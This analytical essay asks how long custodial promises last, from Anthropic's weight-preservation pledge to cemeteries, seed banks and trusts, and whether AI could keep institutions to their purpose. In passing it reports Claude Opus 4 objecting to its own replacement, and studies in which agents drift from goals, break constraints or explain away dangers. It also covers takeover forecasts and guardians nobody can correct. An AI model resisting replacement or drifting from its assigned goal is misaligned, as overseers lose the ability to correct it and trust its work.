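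Anthropic hasn't named a successor to keep the weights if it no longer can. A national archive, a university or Britain's AI Security Institute could hold encrypted copies without being able to open them, as the Svalbard vault does with boxes of seeds. But somebody would have to decide in advance when the holder could receive the key and whether it could run the models or only store them. Publishing the weights would remove the need for a successor, but it would also make them available to criminals. Anthropic is in a good position to negotiate with a successor while it is rich, because a company close to bankruptcy would have little time to do so and its creditors might object.

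### What the pledge is worth

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made an early version of the moral argument in 2022. A wiser generation could make amends to AI systems that people had mistreated through ignorance, but only if the systems' data had been kept. The argument requires only some chance that present models have feelings, and at $1,800 a year even a small chance could justify the cost.

A sceptic can accept the price of storage and still doubt that a model would want to be stored. The model may have no interests to protect, or its interests may concern its conversations, its values or what happens to its users, none of which a file on a disk protects. A future owner could also restart the model for a purpose that harms it, which deletion would have prevented.

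The safety argument has a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4 objected most strongly when its replacement didn't share its values, and keeping its weights wouldn't change which model replaced it. The promise would also have no effect unless a model believed it, and a model might notice that the promise has no auditor, fund or successor.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pledge in 2025 but noted that keeping old models reliably available can be surprisingly expensive. Many fans of the older models want access to them as well as storage. Access also benefits the archive, because Opus 3's subscribers would notice if the model disappeared and probably complain the same day.

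## What the failures and survivals have in common

Anthropic has promised to keep its model weights for at least as long as the company exists, but about half of listed companies in North America disappear from the records within roughly ten years.

### How long organisations last

That figure comes from *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which followed 26,561 listed companies between 1950 and 2009. The paper measured each company's life from the first year it reported sales to the last. About 6,900 companies were still operating at the end, so their full lifespans were unknown. Leaving them out gave a half-life (the time it takes for half of a group to disappear) of seven years, which is too short because it ignores many of the most durable companies.

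A better method counts the years that surviving companies had already lasted. For each age, it takes the share of companies reaching that age that survived the next year, then multiplies these shares together. This gave a half-life of about 10.5 years. Another method, which assumes that the risk never changes, gave about 12.

After their first few years on the market, old companies were about as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones. Companies were slightly less likely to disappear during those first few years, perhaps because they had just raised money. Companies that started out larger tended to last longer.

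With a half-life of ten years, a century is ten half-lives:

0.5^10 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A half-life of 12 years would leave 0.3% of companies after a century, but that estimate is not very reliable because it extrapolates from only 60 years of data. Daepp and colleagues use a higher exit rate in their own extrapolation and get 0.0045%.

British companies show much the same pattern over a longer period. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 listed companies survived from 1948 to 2018. With a ten-year half-life, about 12 would have survived.

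| Group | Share disappearing each year | Left after 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| North American listed companies | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| British listed companies | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| American nonprofits | 1% to 2% | 13% to 37% |
| Nations | 0.5% | 61% |

The nonprofit rates come from Harrison and Oxley's *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth* (2025). An old, large charity is probably less likely to close than the table suggests, since Harrison and Laincz found in *Entry and exit in the nonprofit sector* that the risk of closing falls with age and size. The counts are also a little unreliable, because a charity that forgets to file a tax form can look closed. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vital Records* reports that religious organisations closed at about half the expected rate, but this may only be because most of them don't have to file the form.

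*Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* uses the figure for nations as a rough guess for institutions designed to last. One reader objected that many of the oldest institutions survived by changing their values completely, citing the Catholic Church as an example.

### A duty and its holder can part company

None of these figures measures how often custodial promises fail. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the exits among the North American companies, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. In Britain, takeovers caused 83% of exits. A company that buys another may take on its duties, as Occidental did when it bought Hooker and became responsible for the waste at Love Canal.

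If only bankruptcy and liquidation end a duty, and a successor carries it on in every other case, the annual failure rate falls from 6.7% to about 0.5%, and the chance of lasting a century rises from 0.1% to 58%. The 58% figure is far too optimistic, because a buyer can easily drop a duty that earns nothing. But the gap between 0.1% and 58% shows how much depends on whether a contract or a law binds the buyer.

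An institution can also stop carrying out its duty long before it closes. Boston kept Franklin's money for seventy years without lending any of it. The surviving British companies also moved away from their earlier business, though they did so deliberately and often profitably. Marks & Spencer mainly sold everyday clothing in 1948, and by 2018 food made up 60% of its turnover. Cambridge Judge Business School quotes the study's lesson that companies must adapt to survive. That is good advice for a shop, but a custodian that follows it too freely will survive by abandoning the people it promised to serve.

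The oldest companies raise the same difficulty. In *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, a talk for Long Now, Alexander Rose describes a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old. About 3,100 were in Japan, and 90% had 300 employees or fewer. In another survey, of 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% were in the alcohol business. Rose thinks the key to lasting is getting good at reinvention. A brewery also has customers who notice bad beer, so its survival is little evidence that an organisation will look after somebody who can't complain.

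Rose's best example of a duty that hasn't changed is the rebuilding of the Ise Shrine in Japan, which builders replace with a copy every 20 years. The work takes eight years, must finish by a fixed date, and forces older craftsmen to teach younger ones. This gives them more thorough practice at handing over their duties than most custodians get.

### The cases side by side

Mount Moriah Cemetery in Philadelphia also belongs in the comparison, because different people looked after different parts of it. It opened in 1855 under a governing association. The association's last known member died in 2004, and an employee apparently ran the cemetery until 2011, according to Friends of Mount Moriah Cemetery's *History of Mount Moriah Cemetery*. It then closed with barely $10,000 in the bank. Philadelphia magazine's *What Happens When a Cemetery Dies?* reports more than 150,000 burials there, whereas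 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mount Moriah Cemetery shuts down unexpectedly* (2011) reports more than 85,000.

| Case | Duty | Years held | Money | Who could check | First cause of failure | What was saved, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth vault | Keep bodies frozen | 9 | Relatives' instalments | Relatives, in theory | Payments stopped | Nobody stored there |
| Alcor | Keep bodies frozen | 54 | Payment in advance | Trustees, most with someone in storage | None so far | Its patients, through a funded trust |
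| Lincoln Memorial Park | Tend graves | At least 28 | Grave sales and a care fund | State regulator | Owner fell ill and left | The fund, because the law protects the principal |
| Mount Moriah | Tend graves | 156 | Grave sales | Visiting families | Mismanagement, then no successors | Part of the grounds, through volunteers |
| Leningrad seed collection | Keep seeds alive | At least 85 | The state | Its own staff | None, despite a siege | The seeds, through staff who starved |
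| ICARDA near Aleppo | Keep seeds alive | About 30 | International donors | Its own scientists | War | About four fifths, through copies in Svalbard |
| McLean brain bank | Keep brains frozen | Nearly 20 | A hospital | Staff, twice a day | A false temperature reading | Halves of 32 brains, in formalin |
| Karolinska freezers | Keep samples frozen | 5 | A university | Service team and researchers | A valve nobody reopened | Three freezers, through larger tanks |
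| Franklin's Boston fund | Lend to young tradesmen | 201 | A bequest | Courts, if somebody asked | Too few borrowers | $4.6 million, through safe deposits and a court |
| Love Canal | Keep people away from chemicals | 25 | None set aside | School board and city | Building on and around the site | Residents' safety, through evacuation |
| Hungary's commissioner | Speak for future generations | 3 | State budget | Parliament | A new majority | A weaker post under an ombudsman |
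| Wales's commissioner | Speak for future generations | 10 | State budget | Public spending watchdog | None so far | The post, through a statute |

The column on first causes involves some judgment. For Franklin's trusts, Time's *Ben's Bad Calculation* blames borrowers who fled without repaying. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* adds incompetence, lack of interest, incomplete records and graft. All of these happened, and deciding which mattered most is partly guesswork.

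### Too little money

A shortage of money best explains the early cryonics failures. It also fits Malta's guardians, who resigned over their budget, and most of California's cemeteries. The California Cemetery and Funeral Bureau found that every cemetery with a care fund reported depositing at least the legal minimum, yet 159 of 180 funds fell short.

The Karolinska Institute and the hospitals in Cleveland and Boston were rich, but they still lost what they were guarding. A gauge would have helped the New Jersey cryonics vault more than a donation.

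Some poor custodians also kept up their duties. Leningrad's staff had almost nothing to eat. At Mount Moriah, volunteers cleared a good part of the grounds, and one of them, an investment adviser, cut grass for three hours every morning before work. The upkeep still required resources, but the volunteers gave time instead of money. Nobody can plan on that kind of devotion, and new people have to supply it once the first ones are worn out. The siege of Leningrad lasted less than two and a half years, and a shortage of money probably matters more the longer a duty lasts.

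### Temptation to spend the fund

Fairlawn's owner, Oak Ridge's board and the rival claimants to Franklin's money all wanted to spend a fund on something other than its purpose. Diversion of funds explains few of the first causes in the table, because the early cryonics societies and the sample freezers had no large fund to raid. It becomes important when a custodian collects money in advance. Alcor's prepayments protect its patients from relatives who forget to pay, but they also created a large fund that somebody has to guard.

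Trustees can lose money without anybody stealing it. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, the writer gwern cites the estate of Wellington Burt, an American timber magnate whose trustees invested his money for almost a century. The estate had no scandals and made only minor payments, but gwern estimates that it shrank from about $400 million to $100 million after inflation. It was a family fortune, but a charity could invest just as badly.

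### No willing successor

Lincoln Memorial Park, Mount Moriah and Israel's commission for future generations all ended up with nobody in charge. When Beverly Greenberg died, her father lost his only committed supporter. But two people fought to be the custodian of KrioRus, and Boston never ran out of managers for Franklin's fund. The Karolinska Institute had plenty of people, but it hadn't replaced the one who was supposed to install the thermometers.

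The lack of a successor better explains why a failure becomes permanent than why the trouble began. Mount Moriah had been declining for about 30 years before it closed. A willing successor could have taken over at any point, though each year of neglect made the job less attractive.

Rose thinks that anything meant to last is most at risk a generation after it is built, when it is no longer new but not yet old enough to be venerable. This is plausible for a cemetery or a cryonics company whose founders are dying. But the statistics give it little support, since listed companies show no obvious jump in risk at that age and nonprofits seem to get safer. Companies may be better at succession because they replace their managers all the time.

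### Faults that nobody noticed

Nobody noticed when the second Chatsworth capsule ran dry, and the staff at McLean checked a display that was wrong. Philadelphia let some of Franklin's loans go unpaid for 34 years.

In a surprising number of other cases, somebody did notice the problem. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute saw the alarms days before the samples thawed. Hooker warned the school board about the chemicals. The owners of a cemetery in Lawrence, Kansas, stopped filing legally required financial reports, and state officials waited four years to act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *As cemetery fell into disarray, state officials waited to act*. A spokeswoman said officials had been trying to settle the matter out of court.

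So a better version of the explanation is that the people who knew about the fault had no power to fix it, or didn't think it was their job. It also covers Lincoln Memorial Park, where anyone can see the damage but no public body has to repair it. This version fits more of the table than the other three explanations do, partly because it is so broad. After almost any disaster, one can find somebody who might have prevented it.

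Several losses fit none of the four explanations. War drove the gene banks' staff out of Aleppo and Wad Medani, an election ended the independence of Hungary's commissioner, and Franklin's apprentices disappeared as apprenticeship died out. *A History of Cryonics* reports that in 1974 New York's health department told the Cryonics Society of New York to close its facility or pay $1,000 a day, and that the society returned three patients to their families. Perry (1992) doesn't mention the order and gives other reasons for the losses there. If the order was decisive, the earlier count of eleven losses caused by relatives or unpaid bills is too high.

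### Which safeguards recur

The evidence is strongest for keeping duplicates, because a real disaster tested them. ICARDA had taken back all 116,476 of its Svalbard samples by September 2019. By the end of that year, about 83,000 samples were available to users again, according to Botany One's *Syrian seed rescue a triumph of international cooperation* (2020). ICARDA had a further 13,939 samples in Turkey, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*. A gene bank without copies would have had nothing to plant. Graves and frozen bodies can't be duplicated, so they can't be protected this way.

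The best evidence for an outside backstop comes from Mount Moriah. The US Department of Veterans Affairs manages a plot there with more than 2,400 naval officers and sailors, and a separate plot for soldiers, so these graves still had a custodian when the association that ran the cemetery disappeared. Comparing them with the cemetery's other graves is unusually fair because they share the same ground and neighbourhood. However, the department was looking after graves it had accepted as its responsibility, which is easier than persuading somebody to rescue a bankrupt cemetery. California's counties have mostly resisted rescuing cemeteries. The Cryonics Institute did accept another organisation's patients, but that organisation could still arrange the move.

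Many of the survivals involved custodians with a personal stake, but the evidence that the stake caused the survival is mixed. At Mount Moriah, a military society watched over 96 Civil War graves, and one of the members who worried about them had relatives in the cemetery. A man in his nineties had cleared his wife's plot for forty years. Paulette Rhone, who led the volunteers, had buried her husband there. But most people with a stake look after only their own plot, and Rhone was unusual in taking on the rest. A personal stake also tends to last only one lifetime. It can start a fight, as it did at KrioRus, and Leningrad shows that it isn't always necessary.

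Separate funds are probably the most common safeguard, but they have the weakest evidence of working. Fairlawn had an outside trustee, and its owner still embezzled the money. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Receiver for cemetery in Hutchinson files suit* reports that the man a court appointed to sell the cemetery then sued the trustee for more than $1.05 million, alleging that it had neglected its duties. Lincoln's fund is intact but pays for very little. Alcor's trust looks much stronger than either, but it has never had to survive a lawsuit that ruined Alcor. A separate fund is still worth having, because without one a custodian's creditors can take everything.

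### Famous cases and missing ones

Most of these cases are included because somebody wrote about them. The heroism at Leningrad and the horror at Chatsworth drew attention, while a freezer that stays cold for forty years does not. Small failures also go unrecorded, so nobody knows whether these cases overstate or understate how often institutions fail.

Survivors can also mislead, because luck can look like good design. Imagine 1,000 identical custodians, each with a 2% chance of failing every year. About 133 of them would last a century by chance alone. Someone who studied only those 133 could wrongly credit their habits for their survival, and would have to check how many of the other 867 had the same habits to discover the mistake.

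In the survey of old companies, 90% have 300 employees or fewer. This doesn't show that staying small helps, because the great majority of all companies are that small, and the old ones may even be larger than average. Similarly, the fact that 23% are in the alcohol business means little unless we know what share of companies made alcohol 300 years ago. Long Now itself says there are surprisingly few data-driven studies of what makes such organisations succeed.

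Leaving out failed organisations can make the failure rate look much lower. Cryonicists often answer doubts by citing the age of Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, as Cryonics (2020) does before conceding that most early organisations failed. Those two survivors have a combined 104 years of operation and no failures. Including Cryo-Care and the New York and California societies adds three failures but only about 20 years. The combined failure rate is then roughly 2.4% a year, which would give an organisation about a 9% chance of lasting a century. Alcor's rate today is probably lower, since it learned from those failures, but it is certainly above zero.

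Failures also come in clusters. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in a dispute with gwern over Islamic waqfs, almost none of which have lasted a thousand years. Suppose each year brings a 0.5% chance of a conquest that destroys every waqf in a region. Each waqf then has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a millennium. If a rich founder had split one waqf into a billion tiny ones, a single conquest would have destroyed them all, and an observer who treated those failures as independent might wrongly conclude that the odds of survival were below one in a billion.

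Gwern replied that the real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, so their failures are still evidence about how durable waqfs are. That is true, but Trammell is right that a thousand failures with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

The best protection against all these errors is a full count of cases, including the unremarkable ones. California has such a count for its cemeteries because a 2015 law required the regulator to produce it. Without a similar count for laboratory freezers, it is hard to tell whether the Karolinska Institute was unusually careless or followed ordinary practice and was unlucky.

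## Could AI make institutions last?

Most failed custodians depended on people who died, left, forgot, or assumed a problem they saw was somebody else's job. An AI system doesn't age, and engineers can copy it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) that AGI could let an institution keep to its purpose for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They discuss what would be technically feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

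### From stored values to a lasting institution

The argument starts with how to record an institution's purpose. Written instructions don't cover every case. Franklin's will left unclear whether a medical student counted as an "artificer", and he was dead by the time it mattered. An institution could instead store an AI system that its founders had questioned at length about hard cases, and consult it on each new dilemma. Preserving the file exactly is fairly easy. A computer can store the data several times and use the majority version, so the chance of an uncorrected random error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping copies on several continents would protect the data from any local disaster.

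Next, the institution needs AI systems that pursue its purpose. This requires alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Nobody has solved this problem, but Finnveden and his co-authors think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI would need only human-level ability. It could also be slow and expensive, because a powerful enough institution could stop anyone from running faster, unaligned systems. And its makers could test it in thousands of simulated crises, which nobody can do with a human trustee.

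The AI must then stay aligned. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but an AI system can run correctly and still learn something that changes its goals. The main remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, tell it what it needs to know and follow its judgment. The institution could also give several copies the facts in different orders and have them vote, and it could have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned the most. If it were worried enough about drift, it could even forbid philosophical and technological progress.

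Finally, the institution has to survive threats from outside. The authors assume a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, which could watch anyone capable of threatening it. They worry less about natural disasters, citing an estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that one will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. AI running on nuclear power could also outlast a dust cloud that killed every crop.

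Finnveden and colleagues consider the storage and defence steps solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift because they can't rule out every source of drift. For an ordinary custodian, such as a seed bank or a company's trust, the defence step is also weak because it has no army. However, such a custodian needs to last only a century, which is much easier than lasting a million years.

### Do fresh copies stay faithful?

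*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of this scheme on a small scale. The researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated hedge fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, an older model, run the fund until it drifted, and gave its record to the newer models. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. When the goal changed partway through, many models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

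This complicates the fresh-copy remedy, because a fresh copy has to learn about the case, and the obvious source is the record of the system it is supposed to check. Briefing several copies differently, as Finnveden and his co-authors suggest, might help. Clearer instructions helped one model, GPT-5-mini, which drifted when its instructions were vague about existing shares but stuck to its goal when they covered those shares explicitly. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant to drift.

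Voting among copies of an AI removes only the errors that the copies don't share. Suppose each of five copies is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong in 10%. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that AI coding agents break some constraints much more readily than others, depending partly on how well a constraint fits the model's own values. Copies of one model share those values, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes.

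AI agents can also repeat the Karolinska Institute's failure, where people saw the alarms but nobody fixed the fault in time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to choose between catching nearly every case and keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the program than when a single agent did. Agents in teams checked the whole system less often, and they more often ignored a danger or explained it away.

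Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent who was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it. The Karolinska's freezer room needed much the same thing, but giving a team of AI agents a safety lead is probably easier than reorganising a university.

### Which causes of failure would remain

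| Cause of failure | Earlier example | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff die or leave | Mount Moriah Cemetery | Replace a lost guardian with a copy | Somebody has to own and run the copies |
| Forgetting | The IT company's unlabelled tapes | Read and index every record | Records can be wrong |
| Slow detection | The second Chatsworth capsule | Watch every gauge all the time | Gauges can be wrong, as at McLean Hospital |
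| Nobody acts | The Karolinska freezers | Act at once, if it has clear authority | Agents can leave faults to one another |
| Money runs out | The early cryonics societies | Do some of the work more cheaply | Chips, power and supplies cost money |
| Conquest or a new majority | Wad Medani, Hungary | Keep copies abroad | Others can seize the site or change the law |
| The purpose goes out of date | Franklin's Boston fund | Notice early and suggest a new use | Somebody must decide whether to allow it |

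Removing death from old age may change less than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before they die of old age, while a regime that outlives its leader can change direction under the next one.

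AI would ease the money problem if computation keeps getting cheaper. At the rough prices used for Anthropic's models, keeping one large model running costs about $657,000 a year, which would take an endowment of $16.4 million at a 4% real return. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even a sixfold fall per decade, or about 16% a year, would cut the required endowment to $3.2 million, because *g* in the formula would be negative. However, chips may not keep getting cheaper at that rate, and cheaper computation wouldn't remove the need for liquid nitrogen to preserve a frozen body.

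An AI guardian without an army could do little against force or a change in the law. It could not have stopped the looters from taking the freezers at Wad Medani, and they might have taken its computers too. An AI commissioner in Hungary would have had no lawful way to stop a two-thirds majority from cutting its powers. An AI that could have stopped the majority anyway would be more alarming than what happened to the real commissioner.

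The hardest problem for this argument is that an institution's purpose can become outdated. By 1811 an AI manager in Boston could have noticed the shortage of qualified borrowers and proposed lending to students. Making that change would have required discretion, which most of the safeguards against drift are meant to limit. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that whether a change counts as drift or as a sensible response to new facts depends on the original goal. AI makes the choice between fixed and changeable terms more serious because it might actually be able to enforce the fixed ones.

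The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI's values would stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that companies, cities and nations can outlive their members but often change their values, and that software "consistently rots". An AI institution might limit such change by consulting an original version of itself, which those organisations couldn't do, but rot could stop the original from running.

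### A guardian that nobody can correct

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and makes every military and police AI obey it. He compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way, if each could verify the other's AI.

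A government could make its control permanent in stages. If it was secure for 10 years, it could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and that some people in power will try to stay in power, as they often have.

He presents this largely as a danger. Death has always limited how long people with one set of values can stay in power, and he suspects that moral progress may depend on new people who don't think like their elders. A perfectly faithful guardian would protect a mistake as carefully as a good rule. If Franklin had left one in charge of his Boston fund, it might have spent two centuries looking for married tradesmen under 25 to lend to.

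In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. They could expire after 20 years, or after a set amount of computation, which would bring the review forward if AI sped up the pace of change. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join, so similar terms might help the Manchester Compact too.

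Waiting also has drawbacks. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that some bargains work only while the outcome is uncertain, just as nobody can insure a house against lightning after it has been struck. Hanson adds that any central power strong enough to prevent lock-in could also cause it.

Expiry is also risky for a custodial promise, because a frozen body can't survive a gap between guardians. A safer rule would let the guardian's powers expire but keep the duty in force until another custodian takes over.

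### A task without an end

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, expects AI safety to be a "neverending, unsexy struggle" rather than a problem people can solve once. He argues that alignment would be enough only if AI caused no catastrophe through its wider effects on society and the people controlling it were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which mostly does what its users want. Power stations produce electricity and bombs destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of the institutions that control the bombs. He would therefore prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

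Casper also doubts that one group will monopolise AI. Nuclear weapons might have allowed one country to control the world in the 1940s, but none did. If he is right, the dominant institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe will probably never exist, and any AI guardian will have rivals.

One commenter on the essay said the challenge would last "a few decades at most", because much smarter systems could solve most coordination problems. Another thought Casper undervalued technical work, because safer laboratories are worth inventing even if some researchers refuse to use them. Casper answered that present alignment methods are more likely than not good enough. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests is evidence against this. But his nuclear comparison doesn't depend on those methods working, because even if an AI were perfectly obedient, the public would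 still need protection from whoever gave it orders.

### If the test comes within years

A century may be the wrong span to plan for if AI transforms the world before most of these promises are ten years old. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

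Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

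These forecasts can change a lot in a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. By November, the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a custodian would be unwise to rely on either date.

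Some of the people responsible for the promises think they could be tested soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Faster change could also make institutions fail sooner. Suppose AI packs ten years of upheaval into every calendar year. A custodian that would normally have a 1% chance of failing in a year would then have about a 10% chance. Its chance of lasting ten years would be 37%, the same as its chance of lasting a century at the normal rate. This might apply to a law, a contract or a board, but not to physical failures such as a leaking vacuum seal.

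Oversight will still be needed after 2027. A company's promises will hardly matter if AI systems take over, so they are worth designing for futures in which people stay in control. In those futures somebody will control extremely powerful AI, and everyone else will need a way to check what they do with it. Lifland and his co-authors want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Enforcing that agreement for as long as it lasted would also be a custodial duty.

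Change may also be slower than these forecasts suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they want society to become more resilient rather than rely on alignment alone.

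The record of cemeteries and trusts applies to AI with few changes if Kapoor and colleagues are right. But if the faster forecasts are right, the technology may speed up while overseers keep working at their old speed. California's attorney general has the right to meet senior people from OpenAI every quarter. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, two and a half years' worth of progress at today's pace would happen between meetings.
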